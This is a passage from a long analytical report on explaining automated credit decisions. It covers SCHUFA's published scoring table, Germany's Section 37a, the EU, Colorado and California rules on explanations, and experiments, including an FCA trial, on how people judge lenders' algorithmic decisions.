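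The property criterion looks more vulnerable to gaming. SCHUFA gives 55 points to anyone who has a property loan or guarantees somebody else's. Its reason is that such people default less often, since banks examine them closely and they tend to have stable finances. But if Nora guaranteed her brother's mortgage to get the points, her score would rise from 662 to 717 even though she had taken on a large possible debt. If many people did this, guarantors would become a riskier group, and 55 points would be too many. SCHUFA would notice this if it kept comparing scores with outcomes, and could then change the table. A published score should therefore be checked often, but the risk of gaming isn't much of a reason to keep it secret.

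SCHUFA itself encourages people to act on the criteria by taking out one large loan instead of several small ones, choosing financial products they can keep for a long time, and making any applications close together. The last tip works because several inquiries within 28 days count only once. Following it gains people points without making them safer borrowers, but it also keeps them from losing points for comparing offers, which is what SCHUFA intended.

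Some people in the cases that vzbv collected had the opposite worry and said they felt forced to consider their score when deciding whether to change providers or sign a contract. Consumers can use the table to work out how many points such a decision would lose them. Suppose a man has only one bank contract, a ten-year-old account with an overdraft, and moves it to a cheaper bank. His points for the age of his oldest contract fall from 49 to 0 once the old account no longer counts. If he had no other bank inquiries that year, he loses another 35 for the new contract. In total he loses 84 points, although he is no less likely to pay his bills than before. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on how the score treats changes of contract.

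Getting a first credit card has a similar effect. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no card and none to people who got their first less than six months ago. Together with the inquiry, a new card can lower the score by 59 points at first. After a year, the card earns 23 points and the inquiry no longer counts, so the owner's score is one point lower than if she had never applied. The card raises her score above that level only from the second year on.

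People already lost points for similar reasons when the model was secret, but they couldn't see it. Some may now worry less, because SCHUFA takes nothing off for a first inquiry from outside banking. One new phone contract a year therefore doesn't lower the score, while a second inquiry takes off 28 points. But people can't fully plan for this, because each company decides whether to make an inquiry, and a shop may do so just because a customer is new or has placed an unusually large order.

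The pressure comes from what the score rewards, so an explanation can't remove it. But disclosure has made the problem visible, so a consumer organisation can now argue that switching banks should not lower a person's score by 84 points, and SCHUFA has to defend that specific number.

### What section 37a requires

Since 20 November 2026, Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has governed what may go into such a score and what people may ask about it. The section responds to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of 2023. It allows companies to make automated decisions with scores that predict whether someone will pay, but only under certain conditions. The text and the reasons for it are in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the parliament's legal affairs committee. The Bundestag passed the section two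 days after the report.

The section prohibits calculating a score from a person's name, age, sex or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health or religion. A company must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data it uses matter for the prediction.

The ban on address data may affect SCHUFA's table. The old law let companies use addresses as long as a score did not depend on them alone, and the committee thought this did too little to prevent discrimination. It describes the new ban as having no exceptions, which the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to in its February comments on a draft. The table SCHUFA launched in March gives up to 94 points for time at the current address, and it is hard to see how SCHUFA can calculate that without address data. SCHUFA could argue that the ban is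 meant to stop companies from judging people by their neighbourhood, which length of residence does not reveal. Neither the section nor the committee's reasons mention length of residence, so a court may have to decide. Removing the criterion would take 94 points from people who have lived in one place for 20 years and would not affect Nora's score.

Under the new section, anyone who asks must receive the data and criteria behind their score, the weighting of the criteria that influence it most, the scores and the names of the companies that received them. SCHUFA's table already covers much of this. The section's wording does not require that a company has first refused the person. The Federal Court of Justice's October ruling does require some such disadvantage first, but it concerned the GDPR and information from 2023. As worded, the new section gives people the weighting earlier, which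 would meet much of the criticism in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*.

A bureau must also explain the "Aussagekraft" of the particular score, meaning how much it is worth as a prediction. The committee's reason for these duties is that people often can't understand the consequences of a score without further details. It suggests that a bureau could state a Gini coefficient and compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The coefficient measures how well a model separates people who pay from people who don't:

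Gini = 2A − 1

Here A is the share of randomly chosen pairs of one payer and one defaulter in which the payer has the better score. A model with a Gini coefficient of 0.6 ranks 80 of 100 such pairs correctly, and a model that guesses has a coefficient of 0.

The coefficient would tell Nora something about SCHUFA's model but very little about her 662 points. Everyone scored by the model would receive the same coefficient. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if the model made everyone look twice as risky as they are. The comparison with other people has the same weakness, because it gives her rank without showing how likely she is to default. The section concerns what the particular score is worth, and the plainest way to show that would be to say how many people with about 662 points went on to default. The committee presents the coefficient only as a possibility,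 so a court or a data protection authority could still ask for more.

Finally, the section carries over the GDPR's right to have a human review an automated decision. In its cost estimate, the committee expects about 20,000 challenges a year and allows 15 minutes for each, including gathering the data and writing a reply. That may be enough to correct a wrong date, but it is very little time to work out whether a man who has just moved for a better job has really become a greater risk.

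## New rights to an explanation in the EU, Colorado and California

Section 37a covers scoring in one country. Lawmakers elsewhere have recently written broader rights to an explanation, two in EU law, one in Colorado and one in California. Most of them apply beyond lending, but it is less certain that any would get Nora her score.

### What the four sets of rules require

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one used for hiring, public benefits or credit scoring. People can use this right if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision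 (European Commission, *Article 86*, as amended up to 27 July 2026). The article applies even if an employee made the final decision, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR does not.

It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the article has no separate one. But the 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, so a company could argue that the article has no effect until then.

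Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies only to consumer loans. Member states had to write it into national law with effect from 20 November 2026. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt, quotes its terms. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a person to step in and explain the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

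Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an automated tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

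California approved its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 2027. The rules cover only tools that replace or largely replace human judgement, so they do not apply when a manager seriously weighs the tool's score against other information.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California's rules |
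|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or arguably December 2027 | 20 November 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 |
| Who may ask | People significantly affected who see harm to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed | Colorado residents, and others whom a business assesses for opportunities there | California residents |
| Decisions covered | Those based on a high-risk AI system, for example in hiring, benefits or credit | Consumer loans, if automated processing played a part | Loans, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services, if the tool affected the outcome | Loans, jobs, housing, education and health care, if the tool largely replaced human judgement |
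| What the organisation must tell | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The decision and the tool's role; on request, the tool's name and developer and the kinds and sources of data | The tool's logic and how the business used its output |
| The score | Only its role | Not expressly | Only its role, but draft rules would add the score | Optional |
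| Human review | No | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, if "commercially reasonable" | An appeal to a person, or a right to opt out |

Under the Colorado act, an employee who reviews a decision must have access to the principal factors behind the tool's output, but the act does not expressly give the applicant that access. Draft rules that the state's attorney general published on 11 August would close this gap. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), businesses would have to state the principal reasons for a decision specifically and disclose any personal data, inferences or scores that led to it.

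Under Colorado's draft rules, a business could not use a supplier's secrecy about its methods as an excuse. The law firm summary *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (Fisher Phillips) concludes that employers could not use a tool if its supplier can't produce the principal reasons for an individual result. The final rules may differ from the draft. The Colorado Attorney General's office invited comments until a hearing on 26 October and must adopt the rules by 1 January, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

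### The same refused loan under each law

Suppose Lender A refuses Nora automatically in the EU, Colorado and California. Its model puts her risk of default at 11.9%, and its cut-off is 10%.

Article 86 probably gives her nothing. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence for credit scores. Lender A's model may also be too simple to count as AI. If the article did apply, the lender could tell her that a model had estimated her risk, that the lender refuses anyone whose risk is too high, and that her short history and high card use were the main factors. This would be a conceptual explanation plus a description of the procedure. The article is likely to matter more outside lending, for instance to a job applicant whom a recruiter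 passed over after seeing a low ranking.

Under the Directive, someone at Lender A would have to explain how the two features led to the refusal, listen to Nora's side and reconsider. She has no express right to the figure of 11.9% or to the cut-off, but it is hard to explain how an estimate affected a decision without mentioning either. The duty to explain the "risks" of the processing might help her even more, because one risk is that the estimate is wrong, and the plainest way to explain that risk is to show how accurate earlier estimates were. A lender could reply that "risks" means only general dangers such as faulty data, so a court may have to decide.

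The Directive is also easier to invoke than the GDPR. The man in Nuremberg lost partly because he could not prove that any company had relied heavily on his score. Under the Directive, he would need to show only that the lender's assessment involved automated processing. But the explanation must come from the lender, and a lender that buys scores from a bureau may not know how the bureau calculated them.

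In Colorado, Lender A would already be sending Nora the federal refusal letter. The lender can use that letter to comply with the act if it also contains what Colorado requires, so it could add a few lines about the tool's role and her rights. If her file shows the wrong card balance, she can have it corrected, but the act does not require the lender to correct scores, so she would have to ask for a review to get the 11.9% reconsidered. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

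Under the draft rules, Nora might also receive the 11.9% itself. This would go beyond federal law, which often gives an applicant only the bureau's score, not the lender's own. She would still not learn the cut-off or how many people at 11.9% default. If Lender A ignored the act, she could not sue under it. The National Law Review reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

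California's rules would probably add nothing to Nora's federal letter, because the state privacy law they are based on exempts most of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) expects Colorado's rules to have a wider influence on AI policy, partly because they cover data that California exempts. Nora would have a much better chance of getting an explanation in California if an employer's software had rejected her for a job without anyone looking at her application.

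### What BEUC asks for

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents more than 40 national consumer groups. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks the EU for guidelines that would make Article 86 much stronger than its wording suggests. It says an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs the system used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome.

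BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. This would help people who do not know that a system assessed them and so are unlikely to ask. If a company thinks it owes no explanation, BEUC would require it to give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

BEUC's main demand is that explanations should help people complain. A consumer would first ask the company for an explanation. If the answer suggested that the company had broken the AI Act, she could complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. BEUC also wants the guidelines to make clear that Article 86 does not reduce companies' duties to people under the GDPR. If guidelines are not enough, it wants the EU to consider changing the law.

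BEUC supports its reading with the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, which tied the GDPR's right to an explanation to people's ability to contest decisions. The argument is reasonable, but Article 86 refers to the system's "role", whereas the GDPR refers to its "logic". Bauer and colleagues note that the AI Act does not explain the difference. A company could argue that it only has to say where in the procedure it used the system.

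Some of the violations on BEUC's list would also be very hard to spot in an explanation of one decision. They include biased data and inadequate validation, which means that nobody properly tested whether the system works. A consumer would need the test results to spot these. The position paper does not ask companies to give consumers default rates or similar figures, but its own aim is a good reason to do so.

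### Explanations that describe a different model

A company that is willing to explain its decisions may still be unable to do it well. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that lawmakers expect too much from explanations of opaque models. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The simpler model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, the company could use it instead. The reasons people receive may therefore not be the ones that produced the decision.

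Several imitations of a model can also match its outputs about equally well but give different reasons for them. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations often can't guide people's actions or reveal the actual reasons for a decision.

A hypothetical lender, Lender D, shows how an explanation could mislead an applicant. Its model is too complex to read, but for an applicant like Nora only her short history and high card use matter. To explain its decisions, the lender fits a simple sum to the model's log-odds, weighting the four possible combinations of these two problems equally. The best-fitting sum starts at −2.85 and adds 0.6 for each problem.

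| Applicant | Risk in Lender D's model | Risk in the simple imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Only one of them | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| Both, like Nora | 14.2% | 16.1% |

The imitation is never off by more than two percentage points. But if the cut-off is 10%, it would lead Nora to conclude that paying down her card was enough to get the loan. She would pay it down, apply again, and be refused at 10.9%.

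Lender D could easily have avoided this by running its real model on Nora's data with the lower card use. Counterfactual methods and the baseline Shapley method that Nair and colleagues proposed for refusal letters both run the real model on changed data. The objection is therefore strong against imitations of the model but weaker against methods that run the model itself. It still applies to those methods, because many counterfactuals can be true at once and the lender chooses which to mention.

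Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, though they accept that these are sometimes less accurate. They think lawmakers should face that loss of accuracy openly instead of hoping that explanations will remove it. How much accuracy interpretable models lose in lending is disputed. Bauer and colleagues think complex models frequently predict better and could help people with short credit histories most. For example, a model that considered ten years of punctual rent payments might approve Nora without anyone being able to tell her exactly why.

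On the other side, *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit data usually do. A lender could test this on its own customers by fitting a simple model and a complex one and comparing their predictions. A regulator could reasonably ask to see that comparison before accepting that the lender needs a model nobody can interpret.

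### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski thinks refused applicants need a justification that shows why the bank was entitled to decide as it did, and that even a faithful account of the model would not give them one. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the result, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Judges who rely on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks the same should hold for a bank that relies on a score.

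Some of the evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes from studies in which lawyers saw the output of common explanation tools and were unsure how to interpret it. These studies show that companies should not send such output to customers unedited, but they are weaker evidence that customers could not use the same information in a clearer form.

A justification can reveal a problem that a faithful explanation does not. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. Suppose a lender marks an applicant down because of the age of her car. The lender could explain the decision by telling her that the car counted against her, but to justify it, the lender would have to show why it may use that fact. If it could not, she would have grounds to complain even though the model had worked as designed.

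But a justification written separately from the calculation can hide a mistake. If a coding error had raised Nora's risk from 8.3% to 11.9%, a loan officer could still write a persuasive letter about her short history and her nearly full card. The arithmetic, which Górski considers useless to consumers, would help her more. SCHUFA's points table is a good counterexample to Górski's view, because a customer can use it to notice that the bureau counted two inquiries instead of one.

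A lender also needs evidence, in addition to legal argument, to justify a statistical score. It can defend counting a short credit history against applicants only by showing that people with short histories default more often. To defend the figure of 11.9%, it would need the score's track record, so an applicant entitled to a real justification should be able to ask for that record too.

### Taking the explanation out of the lender's hands

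Most of these proposals leave the lender or the credit bureau to write the explanation, and Bauer and colleagues doubt that either has good reason to be candid. With Shapley attribution, for example, a company could choose a comparison group that hides how much a woman's gender lowered her score. It could also conceal an illegal pattern in its model while telling refused applicants to earn more or borrow less. Credit bureaus have even less reason to be candid with consumers, because their contracts are with the banks.

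Bauer and colleagues add that explanations help some people more than others. Those who understand finance may learn to improve the items the model uses without becoming safer borrowers, while others may give up on applying. Some methods also raise a legal difficulty because they need data about other people, often the data the company used to train the model, and the GDPR restricts reusing personal data for new purposes. The court in Bayreuth did not discuss this problem when it ordered a credit bureau to recalculate scores.

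They propose an independent intermediary that would hold companies' models and training data in confidence. A refused applicant would ask it for a report on the main factors and on changes that would have led to approval. The report might show, for example, that another $1,000 in savings would probably have been enough. Regulators would receive a separate report on the whole model, including how well it performs for different groups. A public agency could do this work, or companies could pay a private firm, which would need strict rules against conflicts of interest.

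This would take the choice of explanation away from the party with the most to lose from a complaint. It would also put many companies' models and customer data in one place, where a single break-in could expose all of them. Applicants would still get only the reasons and counterfactuals, while the performance figures would go to regulators. Training data normally show whether past borrowers repaid, so the intermediary could, with little extra work, also tell applicants the default rate of people with their score.

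### How full transparency could leave consumers worse off

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that a law requiring full explanations could hurt consumers even if explanations cost nothing to produce. In their economic model, two firms sell a product based on AI, such as a loan. A regulator sets the level of explanation, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At a low level, a firm might explain two of the eight features behind a score. The firms then choose their quality, q, and after that their price, p. A customer's benefit from buying is:

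u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here V is the product's basic value to the customer, and θ is how much she cares about quality. The kind of explanation that would suit her is x, and the kind the firm offers is e, so |x − e| is the mismatch between them. The parameter t measures how much a mismatch bothers customers. More explanation shrinks the last term, which disappears at ξ = 1.

So far, customers only gain, but if the firms explain their decisions in different ways, some customers prefer one firm and some the other, which lets both charge more. As ξ rises, this difference matters less and the firms have to compete harder on price. In some cases, full explanations would make both firms lose money and leave the market, so customers would have nothing to buy.

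If the firms use the same method of explanation, too high a requirement causes another problem, because no stable combination of prices and quality exists. The best level for the regulator to require is then:

ξ = min{4 / (9βt), 1}

The cost of providing quality is β. If βt is 0.4, the fraction is 1.11, so the regulator should require full explanations. If βt is 0.8, the fraction is 0.56, so the regulator should require only a little more than half.

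These results depend on several assumptions. There are only two firms, and each has settled on its method of explanation in advance. Customers know the price and quality of both products, and all of them prefer more explanation to less. Explaining a model does not make it less accurate, and nobody uses the explanations to copy or game the model.

The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so nobody is ever refused. In the model, an explanation only makes the product more pleasant. It can't help anyone find an error in their file, contest a decision or get approved next time. Those are the main reasons for giving refused applicants a right to an explanation, so the model can't show that such a right would harm them on balance. In a real credit market with many lenders, a few lenders could also leave without depriving customers of loans.

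The paper's title suggests a stronger case against regulation than its results support. In the main model, requiring explanations generally raises total welfare (the firms' profits plus the customers' benefit) or leaves it unchanged, if the regulator chooses the required level of explanation well. A simplified version, in which firms have little freedom over price and quality, is less favourable to regulation, and Mohammadi and colleagues think it may suit lending better. But none of the four sets of rules clearly requires a company to explain every feature behind a score. The argument would be stronger against a law requiring all lenders to publish their complete formulas.

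## A British experiment with 8,860 adults on four kinds of explanation

Laws that give people a right to an explanation assume that people can use it. In February 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 8,860 UK adults. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) found that people who learned more about how a lender's algorithm worked were slightly worse on average at telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

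### Five credit card applications

Each participant judged five credit card applications. They first read a profile of the applicant, which they had to treat as true and as their own. Then they read a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes, and paid them for every correct answer.

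The algorithm was a decision tree, a model that sorts people with a short series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Every participant saw the same five profiles and decisions, in random order.

| Application | Main facts | Decision | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No debts with a collector, no late payments, income £40,000 | Approved | Right |
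| 2 | Four debts with a collector, 96% of card limit used, income £21,117 | Refused | Right |
| 3 | No debts with a collector, but the lender's data list one | Refused | Wrong data |
| 4 | One debt with a collector, 11% of card limit used, income £180,000 | Refused | Relied too much on one feature |
| 5 | One late payment, 80% of card limit used, income £280,000 | Refused | Ignored a relevant feature |

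Only the explanation differed between participants, and the researchers assigned it at random:

- The data explanation listed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, with the source of each and the average for past applicants. It warned that the algorithm did not always consider all of them.
- The feature explanation listed only the information the algorithm had used, with the importance of each item and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
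- The combined explanation covered the same features and added their sources and averages.
- The rule explanation was the combined one plus the exact rule. For application 4, the rule was to reject anyone with at least one debt collection account opened in the past 24 months.

The feature explanation is conceptual because it lists the factors and the direction of their effect. The rule explanation goes further by letting people retrace the decision. None of the four explanations included the probability of missing a payment or how often the algorithm had been right.

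### What people noticed and what they missed

The table shows the share of people given the data explanation who judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Application | Data | Features | Combined | Combined + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2: right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
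| 4: relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5: ignored a feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The differences on the two right decisions were small and could easily be due to chance. When the data was wrong, the feature and combined explanations helped a little. On the two refusals where the algorithm's reasoning was at fault, all three fuller explanations of the model did worse than the plain list of data.

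The overall ranking depends on the mix of errors. The feature explanation gained 2 points on wrong data and lost an average of about 8.5 on the two flaws in the reasoning. If those two flaws were equally common, the gain would outweigh the losses only if more than about four in five wrong refusals were due to wrong data. The trial can't show how common each kind of error is in real lending.

The effect of the rule is the clearest result because the combined and rule explanations differed only in the rule, so it must have caused any difference larger than chance. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who caught the wrong data from 95% to 93%, the share who caught the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%, and the share who caught the ignored feature from 36% to 31%.

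The data explanation is harder to compare with the others because it differed from them in more than how much it revealed about the model. It showed the applicant's income of £280,000 next to an average of £43,166, while the others left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only people given the data explanation saw it again, beside a figure that made the refusal look strange. Some of the gap on applications 4 and 5 may come from this reminder.

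The researchers' verdicts on those two applications are also debatable. They counted a refusal as wrong if it did not match their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. A real lender might have doubts about someone who had recently paid late and used 80% of their card limit, whatever they earned. The trial included no high earner whom the lender was right to refuse, so a participant who challenged every refusal of a high earner would have got both applications right.

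The trial also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the feature explanation made people worse at spotting flaws than no explanation would have, or only helped them less than the data did. Belton and colleagues thought that asking people to judge a decision without telling them anything about how the lender made it would not be very informative. But such a group would still have seen the applicant's profile and the decision, which is enough to make someone question why an applicant earning £280,000 was turned down.

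### Challenging for the right reason

The lender's message said it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so participants who challenged a decision had to pick a reason from a list. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how often they picked the right one.

Of the people who challenged the refusal based on wrong data, 69% of those given the data explanation said the data were wrong, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged shows that about 64% of people given the data explanation would have sent the lender a useful complaint, compared with about 76% of those given the feature explanation. The feature explanation therefore helped with wrong data much more than the 2-point gain suggests.

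By the same calculation, the fuller explanations look worse in the case of the ignored income. About 31% of people given the data explanation both challenged that refusal and said the algorithm had overlooked something important, compared with about 14% of people given the rule explanation.

Participants could find the wrong data more easily than real applicants could, because they had the correct facts in front of them. A real applicant knows her own life but may not know what a credit bureau has on file. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a lender may hold duplicate entries, or the public records of someone else with the same name, and that applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves. It proves that wrong data gives a person grounds to contest a decision if the model is otherwise sound and the correct data would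 have reversed the result. It concludes that a company should tell people which of their data it used. All four explanations in the FCA trial included this information, and more than nine in ten people in every group challenged the refusal.

### Knowing what to change

Participants also looked again at the applicant with four debt collection accounts and chose, from a list, the change most likely to get the application approved. With the data explanation, 67% correctly chose having fewer such accounts. With each of the other three explanations, the share was 16 to 18 points higher. The trial's summary lists this as a comprehension test, but it also comes close to testing whether an explanation helps someone change the outcome next time, and the conceptual explanation clearly helped with that.

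Adding the rule made no significant difference to the answers. But the researchers asked participants only which factor mattered, and a rule can also show how much that factor has to change. The rule for application 5 rejected people who were using more than 78% of their card limit and met several other conditions. The applicant was using 80% of a £2,000 limit, so paying off £40 would have brought them down to 78%, and the rule would no longer have applied.

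That £40 is also a good reason to question the rule, since it is odd to refuse someone earning £280,000 over such a small sum. Yet fewer than a third of the people who could read the rule challenged the refusal.

Counterfactual explanations do this arithmetic for people, but the evidence that they help is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment that did include a group without an explanation. It compared feature importance scores with two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one value that would have changed the result, such as 70% card use, and an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 50% to 70%. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This makes sense, because a single value doesn't show whether 65% would also have been enough.

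*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes another experiment, in which people acted as the lender and earned £0.12 for each loan request they classified correctly. They rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than other explanations, but this does not show that they made worse decisions when using them.

### More confidence and less accuracy

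In the FCA trial, people given the data explanation were the best at judging decisions overall but the least satisfied. Of this group, 62% agreed that they had enough information about how the lender made its decision, compared with about 78% of people given the rule explanation. In the data group, 72% felt confident about disagreeing with a decision, 4 to 6 percentage points less than in the other groups.

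Belton and colleagues describe this as confidence in judging or challenging decisions, but the annex shows that the question covered only how confident people would feel about disagreeing if they thought a decision was wrong. Someone can be more willing to object, perhaps because she now has details to cite, and still notice fewer decisions that deserve an objection. So the result doesn't prove that people overestimated their ability to spot errors.

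More worryingly, the people who saw the rule were the most likely to say they had enough information, but they caught the fewest flaws in the algorithm's reasoning. They were also the most confused about what the algorithm did. The message told everyone that the algorithm helped employees find risky applications and did not make decisions on its own. Among people who saw the data explanation, 46% chose the right description of this role, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among those who saw the rule. The rule's wording may have caused this confusion, because it ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application.

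A company that asked customers which explanation they found most helpful could easily choose the wrong one. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues ran two experiments on explanations of AI recommendations in services whose quality consumers find hard to judge, such as insurance and health care. They expected more detail to confuse people, but people who got more detail reported feeling that they understood more and were more reassured. In the FCA trial, the most detailed account of the model also left people feeling best informed, but it led to the worst judgements.

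### Two possible reasons

Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information might get in the way partly because an error is harder to spot when there is more to read. For application 3, the data explanation had six rows, while the feature explanation had only one, which contained the mistake. That could explain the small gain on wrong data, and they note that the advantage might disappear with a model that used more features.

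This can't be the only reason, though, because the feature explanation for application 4 also had a single row, and people did worse with it than with six rows.

The second suggestion is that stating a rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it, when they should be asking whether it is a good rule. In application 4, the rule rejected anyone who had a debt with a collector, and the applicant had one, so a participant who checked would have found that the lender followed the rule. The researchers think people may have left it to the algorithm to decide what the rule should be.

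The effects of adding the rule fit this second account fairly well. The rule for application 4 had one condition and the rule for application 5 had four, but each cut the share of people who caught the error by about a sixth. If the amount of text were the main problem, the longer rule should have reduced that share more. This is weak evidence, because the two applications differed in other ways, and Belton and colleagues say they did not design the trial to find out why explanations work or fail.

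Other research gives more support to the idea of overload. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, including the one Stanford HAI described. A total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight.

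In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it any more closely when it was right, even though everyone would have done better on average by following it. Seeing the weights also made people correct the model less when it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave the same results.

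These two experiments also had a group that estimated prices without a model. People with a model made better estimates than that group on ordinary apartments, but worse ones on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seemingly because the model's high estimate pulled theirs up.

The next two experiments suggest ways to avoid the problem. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but the warning essentially eliminated the difference. People who saw the weights had probably overlooked how odd the apartment was.

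The data explanation in the FCA trial may have worked partly as a warning of this kind, because it showed an extraordinary income next to an ordinary average. An explanation that covers only what the model used can't warn people about something the model ignored. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a related result, that people accepted fewer wrong answers from a language model when they saw points for and against each answer. A refusal letter could list the facts in the applicant's favour, including any that did not count.

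Trust may also play a part. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people a price classification task with AI advice and showed only some of them which features had influenced the advice. The researchers measured how often people gave up a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Explanations reduced this directly by making the system more transparent. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with following bad advice. The experiment assigned explanations at random but not trust, so this causal account is less certain than a simple comparison between the groups.

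Refused applicants may be less trusting than people who receive advice, since they want the loan and have a reason to doubt the refusal. They also have more to gain than participants in an online study. Both differences could make applicants better at finding flaws, but could also lead them to challenge correct decisions.

### When people see a probability or a track record

The FCA researchers could have given participants a probability. A decision tree sorts people into groups, and the natural prediction for each person is the share of their group who missed a payment. For application 4, the researchers could have included how many past borrowers with a recent debt collection account went on to miss a payment. They did not, so the trial provides no evidence about empirical explanations.

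Some other experiments have shown people a number, mostly an estimate of how likely an AI's advice was to be right. A review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations of individual recommendations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones, but did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the AI's predicted probability. The review also covers a study of 72 people by Zhang and colleagues, in which trust rose and fell with the AI's stated probability. That is sensible if the probabilities are calibrated, but poorly calibrated ones could mislead people.

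People seem to respond to an AI's certainty even when an explanation doesn't affect them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 5.7 or 5.8 on a seven-point scale with any of the explanations or with none. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

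People can easily ignore an AI's track record, however. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI did as well as its record suggested, they could have scored far higher by copying it. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to switch to an AI answer that contradicted theirs. Explanations raised their confidence further, while accuracy fell to 48.8%.

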